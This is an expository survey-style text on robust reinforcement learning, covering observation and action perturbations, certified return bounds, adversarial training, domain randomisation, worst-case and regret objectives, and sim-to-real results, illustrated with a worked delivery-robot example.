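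Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to prove that there may be no best policy among those that use only the current observation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that is best when observations are correct has a value of 100 from every state, but its value falls to 0 under the worst observations. Choosing actions by coin toss has a value of 50 in both cases. They concluded that the classic definition of an optimal policy probably doesn't suit this problem, and suggested studying policies with memory.

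### Penalising changes in the policy

One defence is to train a policy that acts almost the same way at every reading in B(s). Zhang and colleagues proved that wrong readings lower the value of any state by at most

α · max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of TV( π(s), π(ŝ) ), with α = 2·[ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ]·max |r|

Here TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities at the true and the false reading. At γ = 0.9, α is 182 times the largest reward. Two returns can never differ by more than 20 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if TV is below about 0.11. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to penalise changes in the action probabilities than as a guarantee.

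The training adds three steps to an ordinary algorithm:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. For each state, search B(s) for the reading that changes the policy's action most.
3. Add the size of that change, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity that training minimises, and update the policy.

Ordinary gradient ascent can't start from the true reading, because the change and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the gradient steps or used a convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on the change over the whole ball. For agents that choose from a short list of actions, the penalty encourages the preferred action to remain preferred at every reading in the ball.

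The tests used simulated walking bodies and Atari games. On the Humanoid task, an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 5,271 with correct readings and 884 under the strongest attack. With the penalty, the scores were 6,624 and 6,074. In Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered an ordinary agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. An agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. Simply adding attacked readings to the training data often made agents worse. On the Hopper task, it reduced the score with correct readings from 3,168 to 174.

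### Training against a learned adversary

These scores depend on which attacks the experimenters tried. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by most of the same group, describes a search for a stronger attack. When the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning. The adversary observes the true state and chooses a shift, which the program clips to the permitted ball. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and it doesn't need access to the policy's inner workings.

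On the four-legged Ant task, the strongest earlier attack reduced an ordinary agent's score to 268. The learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the Ant walk the wrong way. An agent trained with the penalty scored 3,412 under the earlier attack but 2,511 under the learned adversary, so the earlier tests had overstated its robustness.

The 2021 paper then alternates between training the adversary against a fixed agent and training the agent against a fixed adversary. Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a POMDP, where memory can help, so some of the agents used a recurrent network that takes in past readings and actions. In a small grid world with traps, an adversary that shifted the reading by one square kept driving a memoryless agent into a trap. A controller with eight internal memory states almost cancelled that adversary's effect, though the adversary was not given the chance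 to adapt to it.

The table gives each method's score with correct readings and its lowest score across six kinds of attack. For each method, the experimenters trained 21 agents and reported the scores of the one with median robustness.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Penalty alone | Learned adversary, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
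| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining the learned adversary, memory and the penalty gave the most robust agents on every task, but the penalty still mattered a great deal. On Ant, agents with the learned adversary and memory but no penalty scored only 716 under attack, and agents with memory but no training adversary scored −513.

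Taking turns can also fail. In the fork example, the adversary's best reply to a robot that trusts its sensor is to swap the two readings. The robot's best reply is then to do the opposite of what the sensor suggests, which the adversary can defeat by showing the true reading. If both sides always switch to their best reply, they cycle through these strategies and never reach the coin toss. Training with small updates may avoid this, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

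According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the earlier alternating methods used twice as many training steps and worked only with on-policy algorithms, which need fresh data for each update. The paper proposes an off-policy alternative, which can reuse old data.

### Certified lower bounds

Testing a policy against particular attacks shows only that it withstood those attacks. A certificate is a calculated lower bound on the policy's return that holds for every error in the uncertainty set, or with a stated confidence.

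At each decision, CARRL, a method from 2020, computes a bound for every action, which is the lowest estimated value over all true states within ε of the reading. It then takes the action with the highest bound. IEEE Spectrum's *To Learn To Deal With Uncertainty, This AI Plays Pong* describes how CARRL moved the paddle slightly up or down so that some part of it would still meet the ball if the reading was a little off. In a collision-avoidance simulation, allowing for too much error made the moving object avoid its goal as well as the obstacle. The bound is on the network's estimate of the value, so it is only as accurate as that estimate.

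Certifying the return of a whole episode is harder, and in 2020 Zhang, Chen and colleagues considered it impossible for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. In Pong, they could prove that no permitted error would change any action during the test games, so the errors could not change the score either. In another game, RoadRunner, they could prove this for only 47.5% of actions.

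Randomised smoothing avoids having to analyse the dynamics. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before it acts. If the adversary shifts a reading by δ, it only moves the centre of the noise, and the total variation distance between the shifted and unshifted noisy readings is

2Φ( δ / 2σ ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Everything that follows depends on the reading only through its noisy version, so the expected return can fall by at most this distance times the range of possible returns.

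Suppose the delivery robot takes 100 position readings per trip, adds noise of 1 metre to each, and earns 8.1 on average when the sensor is accurate. Payments lie between 0 and 10. If one reading may be wrong by 0.2 metres, the distance is 0.08, and the robot still earns at least 7.3 on average. If every reading may be wrong by that much, the errors have a combined Euclidean length of 0.2 × √100 = 2 metres. The distance is then 0.68, and the guarantee falls to about 1.3. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee, but the robot then has to steer by worse readings.

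*CROP* (2021) uses this kind of smoothing to bound either the mean or a chosen percentile of the return. Its second method calculates how large an error must be to change the action in each state, then searches through the sequences of actions that permitted errors could cause. The lowest return among these sequences is an absolute lower bound.

The average return has to be estimated from sampled runs, which adds some uncertainty. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accounts for this uncertainty with Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 trips and 99% confidence, the correction would lower the robot's guarantee by another 0.16.

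A good average can still hide many failed trips. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a risk-averse score:

(1/β) · ln E[ exp( β · return ) ], with β < 0

For small β, this is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance. The long route over the bridges gives a return of 10 with probability 0.81 and 0 otherwise. Its score is 7.2 at β = −0.1 and 6.0 at β = −0.2, so the more cautious designer, who uses β = −0.2, would prefer the local parcel, which gives a certain return of 7.

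Li and colleagues assume that the whole error falls on the first reading. They cite a proof by Kumar and co-authors that, under Gaussian smoothing, an adversary with a limit on its total error gains nothing by spreading it over several readings. In tests on two standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, policies trained with some risk aversion generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained on average return alone, even when the certificate concerned the average return. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious, which lowered the bounds again.

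Their certificates still cover only small errors. On Lunar Lander, one of the control tasks, they used noise of 0.05 and considered total errors of up to 1. At an error of 0.2, the distance in the formula is already 0.95, so any return guaranteed from it is close to the lowest possible.

### When a different action takes place

In the cases so far, the policy chose the wrong action because of a wrong reading. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, consider a policy that chooses well but whose choice isn't carried out. In their first model, the adversary replaces the chosen action with another one with probability α. In their second, which applies to actions such as steering angles or forces, it mixes its own action ā into the agent's action a, so that the system carries out

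(1 − α)·a + α·ā

They compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant interfering force.

The first model turns into a robust MDP. If the agent chooses a in state s and the adversary would choose ā, the probability of each next state is

(1 − α)·P(s, a, s′) + α·P(s, ā, s′)

and the expected reward is the same mixture of the rewards for the two actions. Letting the adversary try every possible ā, or any random choice among them, gives a set of kernels and rewards. The adversary chooses separately in each state, so the set is rectangular, and a best policy exists that uses neither memory nor randomness. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) points out that this model is closely related to total variation sets. Replacing the action with probability α changes the next-state distribution by at most α in that distance.

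However, this set is much smaller than a total variation ball of radius α, because the adversary can only use actions that the agent could take. Suppose α is 0.1 and each bridge fails with probability 0.1. On the island, the worst replacement for going on is to drop the parcel, which gives a reward of 7.5, so the island is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 8.85. Crossing from the depot is then worth 0.9 × 8.85 ≈ 7.97. The worst replacement there is the local parcel, with a reward of 7, so choosing to cross is worth about 7.87. If the adversary could instead throw the robot off each bridge with an additional probability of 0.1, as a total variation ball permits, the long route would be worth 6.4. Action robustness therefore protects a robot with faulty motors, but it doesn't protect against ice if none of the robot's actions has the same effect as ice.

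The second model may require a random policy. Suppose a robot has to steer around a post straight ahead. Its steering ranges from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and α is ½. Its reward is the distance of the actual steering from 0. Whatever fixed angle the robot chooses, the adversary can choose the opposite one and send it into the post. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between hard left and hard right, and the adversary can't see the result, the robot earns ½ on average.

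An advantage of both models is that the designer has to choose only α. Tessler and colleagues argue that a heavier robot behaves as if a force were pushing against it, so training against action errors should also help with errors in the robot's mass. They report that this training produced policies that were robust to sudden disturbances and changes in mass. It also improved performance without disturbances, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from steadier learning.

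### Robot policies that take in images and instructions

Robots often have errors in their observations and actions at the same time. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind the state-adversarial model) fine-tunes vision-language-action policies by reinforcement learning while adding noise to their observations and actions. These policies are large pre-trained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements.

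It penalises the policy when the probability of the chosen action changes sharply with the input, as measured by the gradient. It also penalises the policy for moving its actions far from those of an earlier version, because abrupt updates made the robot's behaviour unstable. The paper reports that the resulting policies were significantly more robust than those from earlier methods across several robotic environments.

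Its theory explains less than the experiments suggest. The bound on the loss contains a factor L^H, where H is the number of steps and L is how much the dynamics can magnify a small deviation in one step. With L = 1.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 13,800. The bound also adds up the sizes of all the updates made during training, whether or not they improved the policy, so it is lowest when the policy is never updated.

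RobustVLA is motivated by changes in lighting, occlusion and camera, but its analysis covers observation errors with a bounded norm. A policy may be robust to such errors without being robust to those changes, or the reverse.

### What a distance between images leaves out

The attack on Pong could change every pixel of an 84 × 84 greyscale image by 1/255. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this amounts to a Euclidean distance of at most 84/255, or about 0.33. A single pixel stuck at white where it should be black gives a distance of 1, so the image lies outside a ball of that radius, although a person would hardly notice the change. Glare on the lens or a leaf in front of the camera changes hundreds of pixels completely. A ball large enough to contain such images would also contain images in which the road, the bridge or the customer has vanished, and a policy that had to act the same way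 on all of them would have to ignore its camera.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) says it uses norm balls because many existing studies do, and suggests that its framework could extend to rotations and changes in colour or brightness. The designer would then specify a range for the angle or the brightness, much as she can specify a range of wind speeds for the bridges. The uncertainty set would include the changes she specifies, which robustness within a norm ball does not guarantee protection against.

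The available evidence suggests it carries over poorly. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied six simple changes to the images in five Atari games: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifting, compression artefacts and a change of perspective. None required knowledge of the policy. In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees reduced the ordinary agent's performance by 99.7%, and shifting it by one pixel along each axis reduced it by 98.5%, compared with 98.2% for an attack computed against the policy. In Pong, shifting the image by two pixels along one axis and one along the other lowered the score to −21.

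Korkmaz also found that agents trained to resist worst-case pixel changes were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several of these simple changes. The strength of each change varied from game to game, so the results show that damaging settings exist but not how often a camera would produce them. The experiments covered only Atari games, and none of the six changes added a new object to the scene.

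Better training can in principle restore an agent's performance on slightly rotated images, because they still contain the information it needs. Occlusion can remove that information. If a leaf hides the only sign that distinguishes the left fork from the right one, the two states look the same, and no policy that relies on that image alone can average more than one half. To do better, the robot needs another sensor, a memory of what it saw earlier, or a way to move and look again.

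The set B(s) contains false readings of a state s that the model lists, so it can't account for an object the model leaves out. If a cow is standing on the bridge and no state includes a cow, there is no true state from which to measure the error. The agent may read the scene as an empty bridge or a closed gate, and the designer can't say which is closer to the truth. Even a perfect camera wouldn't help, because the policy has no action planned for what the camera shows.

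## Training neural network policies to be robust

Robust value iteration stores a value for every state and solves a minimisation for every state and action. This is easy for a delivery robot with a handful of states. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, describes its state with 17 numbers, and dividing each into ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states. For problems of this size, designers represent the policy with a neural network and improve it through trial runs in a simulator.

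Finding the disturbance that hurts a given policy most is itself a reinforcement learning problem, about as large as the agent's own. Exact methods that solve for both the agent and the adversary take time that grows exponentially with the number of actions, as Pinto, Davidson and colleagues point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Designers therefore search for bad environments or draw them at random. Either method can miss the worst one, so it lacks the guarantee that an exact solution provides.

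### Alternating training against an adversary

Pinto and colleagues extended Morimoto and Doya's scheme of an actor and a disturber to deep neural networks, keeping the idea that a modelling error acts like an outside force. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a push against the foot. An adversary that can push the robot may therefore stand in for many errors, and the designer doesn't have to list every parameter that could be wrong. Training goes as follows:

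1. Choose the points where the adversary may push and the largest force it may use, and give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run both networks in the simulator, and update the agent to increase its reward.
3. Hold the agent fixed, run them again, and update the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the agent's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trains a policy against an adversary that applies forces to the simulated robot. It aims at the max-min objective, with the forces the adversary may apply in place of the uncertainty set and the maximum force in place of the radius. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the adversary could push each foot. On HalfCheetah, it could also push the torso.

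Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. With no disturbance, their best robust policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best ordinary policy, and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,418. Scores on Swimmer and Hopper were about equal. Robust training therefore did little or no harm to performance without disturbances, perhaps because the adversary made the agent practise recovering from awkward positions. When they changed the mass and friction, which the adversary had never altered, the robust policies kept more of their reward under most combinations. All these tests were in simulation. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same alternating procedure to train a controller for small uncrewed aircraft.

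### How adversarial training goes wrong

The adversary can be too strong for learning to start. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from completing its task. If every run fails whatever the agent does, the runs don't show which actions are better. The reward would then stay near its starting level, even though the same agent learns normally without the adversary.

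*Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tunes the limit on the adversary's force until the agent gets enough adversarial training but can still reach its usual performance. The limit then depends on what the agent can learn to withstand, so someone still has to check whether it covers the disturbances the robot will meet.

An agent can also learn to beat only the particular adversary it trains with. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north at a certain spot, the robot learns to push north there and may become unstable when the wind stops. To test for this, they swapped adversaries between training runs. Agents scored well against their own adversary but very badly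 against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same limits.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar failure. When a new adversary was trained against the finished driving policies, the policy from the alternating method earned about the same reward as the one from ordinary training. A policy trained in a non-zero-sum game, where the adversary's reward was not simply the negative of the agent's, kept its failure rate at zero.

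The two players can also cycle, as in the fork example, where the wind changes sides whenever the robot learns to resist it. The reward then rises and falls repeatedly, and the agent beats its current adversary but loses to a saved copy of an earlier one.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained several adversaries at once as a remedy. Each run uses one adversary, picked at random, and it is the only adversary that learns from that run. If the agent specialises against one adversary, the others can exploit it. The adversaries add their actions to the agent's, at up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. The researchers then tested the agents on bodies with altered mass and friction. The table gives average rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

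| Training | Mass and friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal | Friction altered differently in each body part |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 472 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 913 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 1,598 |
| Random mass and friction | 2,662 | 1,636 |

A single adversary helped on one test and slightly hurt on the other. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues found a more consistent benefit because their adversary pushed on carefully chosen parts of the legs. On HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, using three or five adversaries improved on ordinary training by only about 2% to 15%. More adversaries aren't always better, because they share a fixed number of simulator steps, so each gets less practice. On Hopper, the benefit stopped growing after three adversaries.

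Adversaries may also be too weak. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains motion policies for humanoid robots, argues that an adversary in a zero-sum game is not guaranteed to keep improving, and that if it stops, the motion policy overfits to a weak adversary. The paper instead gives the adversary its own objective by rewarding it for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the motion policy's value.

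A high reward at the end of adversarial training can mean either a strong agent or a weak adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings by testing on separate environments instead of relying on the training reward.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy in randomly drawn environments instead of ones chosen by an adversary. The designer sets a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass or friction. The simulator draws new values at the start of every run, usually uniformly from these ranges, and training maximises the average return. The ranges take the place of the uncertainty set, but a bad environment affects the average only in proportion to how often it is drawn.

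Crossing both bridges earns more than delivering the local parcel, on average, over the ten equally likely failure probabilities that the delivery robot's engineer considered earlier. A robot trained with domain randomisation would therefore cross, although crossing earns less than the local parcel when the failure probability is 0.25, the highest of the ten.

Vinitsky and colleagues found that training with random mass and friction gave the best results on Hopper and Ant but did badly on HalfCheetah. Friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times normal and mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. Tested on these ranges, the randomised policy scored 3,864, while a policy trained without variation scored 5,659. The randomised policy had learned to run well at low friction and did much worse at other values. When the researchers changed the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, the randomised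 policy became the most robust.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the average objective encouraged this trade-off, and they also partly blame optimisation difficulties. The objective can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary policy had a higher average over the same ranges, and a training procedure that maximised the average would have found a policy at least as good. An engineer can check for this problem by comparing the randomised policy with an ordinary one at each setting separately. If the ordinary policy does better on average, the training has failed, even if the ranges were well chosen.

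### Training on the worst simulated models

A designer who wants more protection can train the policy on only the worst few per cent of cases. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) does this with a small change to domain randomisation. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 sets of physical parameters and runs the policy once with each. It then updates the policy using only the fraction ε of runs with the lowest returns, which is 24 runs when ε = 0.1. Setting ε to 1 gives ordinary domain randomisation, and smaller values move the objective towards the worst case.

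In the Hopper experiments, torso mass varied between 3 and 9, with draws concentrated around 6, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied. The policies were tested on a grid of parameter values.

| Fraction of runs used for training | Average return | Return exceeded in 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
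| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Training on the worst 10% of runs lowered the average return by about 5% but more than doubled the return exceeded in 90% of tests. Reducing the share of runs from 10% to 5% lowered both returns, possibly because the policy was then learning from only 12 runs per round.

Learning also became unstable if the experimenters used a small ε from the start, because the agent then trained only on its worst runs and had little chance to discover what a good run looked like. They avoided this by training on all runs for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst fraction for the next 100.

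Because the algorithm runs each set of parameters only once, a poor result can come from bad luck rather than a bad model. This would matter a great deal for the delivery robot. Over the engineer's ten failure probabilities, about 22% of trips across both bridges fail, so the worst 20% of trips all earn 0, compared with the earlier average of 6.26 for the worst 20% of *models*. To train on the worst models, she would have to run many trips with each failure probability and rank the probabilities by average reward. The problem is smaller for Hopper, whose movements depend much less on chance.

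Training doesn't have to vary every parameter that may change. When Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the mass at 6 during training but varied the other three parameters, the policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though it was less robust than a policy trained with varying mass.

### Choosing environments by regret

A policy's regret in an environment is the difference between the best return possible there and the return the policy earns. The designer can minimise the largest regret instead of maximising the lowest return. If an environment is so harsh that every policy earns 0, a worst-case adversary will choose it repeatedly, and the agent will learn nothing. The regret there is also 0, so training that selects environments with high regret will avoid it.

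For the delivery robot, always crossing has its largest regret, 7 − 5.63 ≈ 1.38, when each bridge fails with probability 0.25. Always taking the local parcel has its largest regret, 8.84 − 7 = 1.84, when each bridge fails with probability 0.06. The table compares the four objectives over the engineer's ten failure probabilities.

| Objective | Cross both bridges | Local parcel | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
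| Worst case, as in adversarial training | 5.63 | 7 | Local parcel |
| Average over the worst 20% of models | 6.26 | 7 | Local parcel |
| Average, as in domain randomisation | 7.79 | 7 | Cross |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 1.38 | 1.84 | Cross |

The robot can reduce its largest regret to about 0.79 by crossing on 57% of trips, chosen at random. Regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss, so it suits a designer who worries about timid behaviour, but not one who has to keep the return above a fixed minimum.

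In large problems, the trainer seldom knows the best possible return in each environment. It can estimate this return by training a second agent on the same environments, and then choose those where the second agent does much better than the first. If the second agent also does poorly in an environment, the estimated regret (the gap between the two agents' returns) is too low, and training may neglect that environment. The designer still has to specify which parameters the trainer may vary and how far.

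### Identifying the current environment

All the policies so far have to work without information about which environment they are in. A policy can instead infer this from recent experience and adapt. Suppose the failure probability depends on the wind and the robot has a wind gauge at the depot. It can cross whenever the failure probability is below about 0.163 and otherwise deliver the local parcel. Over the same ten values, its expected reward would average 7.94 and never fall below 7, which is better than either fixed plan.

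Without the gauge, the robot could estimate the failure rate only by crossing the bridges. A cautious robot that always takes the local parcel would learn nothing about them, while one that crosses to gather data would fail on some trips.

In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) train a policy to identify what it can about its environment and to be robust to what it can't identify. In their example, a robot arm must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts all sizes. The arm can tell after a few movements how strongly it responds to commands, but it can't measure the peg without trying to insert it. It should therefore adapt to the response and allow for any peg size.

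SIRSA starts each episode with an uncertainty set, given as a centre and a width for each hidden parameter. At every step, several neural networks predict the parameters from the arm's recent movements. The average of their predictions becomes the new centre, and the spread becomes the new width. The policy receives this set along with the state. During training, SIRSA draws parameters from the current set, estimates the policy's value under each draw, and updates the policy to raise the average of the lowest fraction of these values. The set therefore shrinks for parameters that can be identified from the arm's movements, and the policy stays cautious about the rest.

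Xie and colleagues describe their goal as minimising the largest regret over environments that can't be distinguished using the data. But their algorithm optimises the tail average, and the bridge example shows that these two objectives can lead to different actions.

They tested each policy on 20 new sets, running it in 50 environments drawn from each set. The table shows the policy's lowest return among the 50 environments, averaged over the 20 sets.

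| Method | Peg insertion | HalfCheetah | Minitaur (four-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious policy for the full range (EPOpt) | 43.2 | 2,272 | 172.2 |
| Cautious policy that receives the starting set | 70.6 | 3,806 | 183.1 |
| Identification without caution | 73.7 | 3,774 | 174.0 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 4,146 | 187.8 |

Most of the improvement over EPOpt came from giving the policy a narrower starting set, before any identification. On peg insertion, the narrower set accounted for about 27 of the 40 points. On Minitaur, the differences were mostly within the margins of error, which suggests that knowing the exact parameters mattered little there.

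A simpler test compared the two kinds of parameter. In one version, a moving point had to get around an obstacle whose size it could learn only by touching it. In the other, it had to allow for an unknown speed that it could work out after one step. Cautious training gave a better worst case when the size was uncertain, and identification gave a better worst case when the speed was uncertain. Identification thus beats a fixed cautious policy when the agent can easily learn the hidden quantity before it has to commit to a course, and when different values call for different actions.

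When the parameters changed every 50 steps on HalfCheetah, SIRSA also scored higher than the cautious policy that received the starting set (4,913 compared with 4,336). When the starting set didn't contain the true parameters, SIRSA's performance fell more slowly than the purely cautious methods' did, because its predictions could move outside the set. These experiments were also limited to simulation. Training requires the true parameters of every simulated environment, which a simulator can supply.

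In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) train one network that adjusts to changes in both rewards and dynamics. They assume that each reward function and each kernel is a weighted sum of shared features, so two lists of weights describe an environment. On grid tasks with new combinations of rewards and dynamics, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 91.3% when only the dynamics varied in training and 86.8% when only the rewards did. Despite its name, the method aims for good average performance over the set. Someone also has to measure or infer the weights for each new environment.

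### From simulation to hardware

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented early test of these ideas on a real robot, a project at OpenAI. Standard software worked out the moves, and a policy trained only in simulation had to carry them out with a five-fingered hand.

Training began in a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real robot hand, and a program adjusted the ranges for domain randomisation as training progressed. The program regularly set one parameter to the edge of its current range, drew the others at random, and measured the policy's success. It widened that parameter's range if success was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if success was below a lower one. The designers chose the parameters and thresholds, while the policy's progress determined the ranges. By the end, gravity varied from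 6 to 14 metres per second squared, the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

In a comparison on an easier task, turning a plain block, policies trained on wide fixed ranges from the start learned much more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the longer they took. Poor performance with wide ranges can mean that training should start with narrower ones. It can also mean that a policy has to be cautious to handle the full ranges. In the tests of Xie and colleagues, EPOpt's policy for the full HalfCheetah range averaged 2,717, well below the 4,851 of a policy that knew the true parameters. Widening the ranges gradually may speed up learning, but it can't help if no single policy does well across the whole range.

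Akkaya and colleagues gave each cube policy ten trials on the real hand, using the same scramble. A full scramble required 43 successful turns and flips, and half a scramble required 22.

| Training | Average successes | Half scramble completed | Full scramble completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about 2 weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about 2 weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months at larger scale | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
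| The same policy, with cameras replacing sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% for the full scramble is two successes in ten trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In the like-for-like comparison, automatic ranges roughly doubled the number of successes, but neither policy completed half a scramble. The better results also took months of training at a larger scale, with about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total.

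The hand seemed most likely to drop the cube early in a trial or after getting stuck on a difficult turn. Akkaya and colleagues suspect the policy's memory is responsible. In simulation, the policy's flips became about 1.6 seconds faster over a trial as it adjusted to the particular hand and cube. Early in a trial, the policy had not yet gathered information about them, and after a long pause it may have lost some of that information. When the researchers disabled a joint in simulation, the policy adapted but never fully regained its earlier performance. The real hand could still make several turns with a rubber glove on or some of its fingers tied together, though the researchers didn't measure how often.

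Randomisation was also essential for the vision system. Without it, the estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. With it, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The project also showed that manually chosen ranges can be very specific to one machine. An earlier policy for turning the block had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings.

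Data from the real system can show which simulated values are wrong. EPOpt uses this data by comparing real runs with each simulated model's predictions and giving more weight to the models that fit. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this step with a simulated Hopper in place of a real robot, setting its mass and friction far from the values that were likely under the training distribution. After five runs on this Hopper, the method produced a policy that could hop without falling, and after eleven it produced a good one. Ordinary learning from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 runs.

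Swift, a racing drone, also combined training in simulation with data from physical flights. It flew at its physical limits and estimated its speed and position from onboard sensors alone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that it raced three human champions, including the world champions of two international leagues, and won several races against each.

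## Testing a robust policy

With a neural network, nobody can be sure that training found the worst environment in the set, so an engineer has to turn off learning and test the finished policy in conditions she chooses herself.

### Six tests for the delivery robot

Suppose the engineer has logged 1,000 crossings of each bridge and allows for failure probabilities up to 0.143. Her robust policy crosses both bridges, and she compares its pay with the guaranteed 7 for the local parcel.

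| Test | Conditions | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal score | Both bridges fail with probability 0.1 | 8.10 |
| Inside the set | Both fail with probability 0.143, the edge of the set | 7.34 |
| Beyond the edge | Both fail with probability 0.2 | 6.40 |
| Several shifts at once | Both fail with probability 0.143, and the far customer pays 9 | 6.61 |
| A shift during use | The wind rises on the way, and the second bridge fails with probability 0.3 | 6.30 |
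| An adversary trained against the finished policy | The adversary sets each failure probability, up to 0.143 | 7.34 |

A robust policy's nominal score is useful mainly when compared with an ordinary policy's, because the difference, here zero, is how much nominal performance is lost in exchange for robustness.

A policy's scores inside the uncertainty set show whether training worked. The engineer needs the lowest score as well as the average. She should also test the corners of the set, where several quantities are at their limits. If the policy does badly there, widening the set won't help.

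Testing a policy outside the uncertainty set shows how quickly its performance declines where the guarantee no longer applies. The delivery robot's reward falls smoothly as conditions move further from the set, but a walking robot might keep its score at first and then suddenly start to fall over.

Testing one quantity at a time can miss a dangerous combination. The long route is worth 7.34 if only the failure probability changes, to 0.143, and 7.29 if only the payment changes, to 9. Both values are higher than the local parcel's, but the two changes together reduce the route's value to 6.61.

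If the second bridge gets worse while the robot is on the island, dropping the parcel there would raise the average to 6.75. A policy that scores 6.30 therefore either doesn't notice the change or doesn't act on it.

The adversary should find no score below 7.34, the calculated worst case. A lower score would show that the calculation was wrong. The engineer learns less if the adversary fails to find one, because the adversary may be weak, as the first attacks on the simulated Ant turned out to be.

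Chance affects all these scores. A trip over the bridges earns either the full reward or nothing, so the average of 20 trips at the edge of the set has a margin of error of about 1.9 either way. The engineer would need about 630 trips to tell 7.34 from 7 with 95% confidence. If she tests many settings and reports the lowest score, she will tend to pick one that was low partly by chance, so she should retest that setting with new trips. With a neural network, she should also train several copies from different random starts, because the same procedure can produce policies of very different quality.

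### RobustRLlib

Researchers have usually tested each robust method on tasks and disturbances of their own choosing, which makes the methods hard to compare. Chen, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) brought 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones into a single library, *RobustRLlib*, with a common set of tests. By their count, no earlier robustness benchmark had evaluated more than four robust algorithms. Two of the 17 are also designed to keep a safety cost within a limit. Some of the algorithms learn online, by acting in a simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed record of about a million steps.

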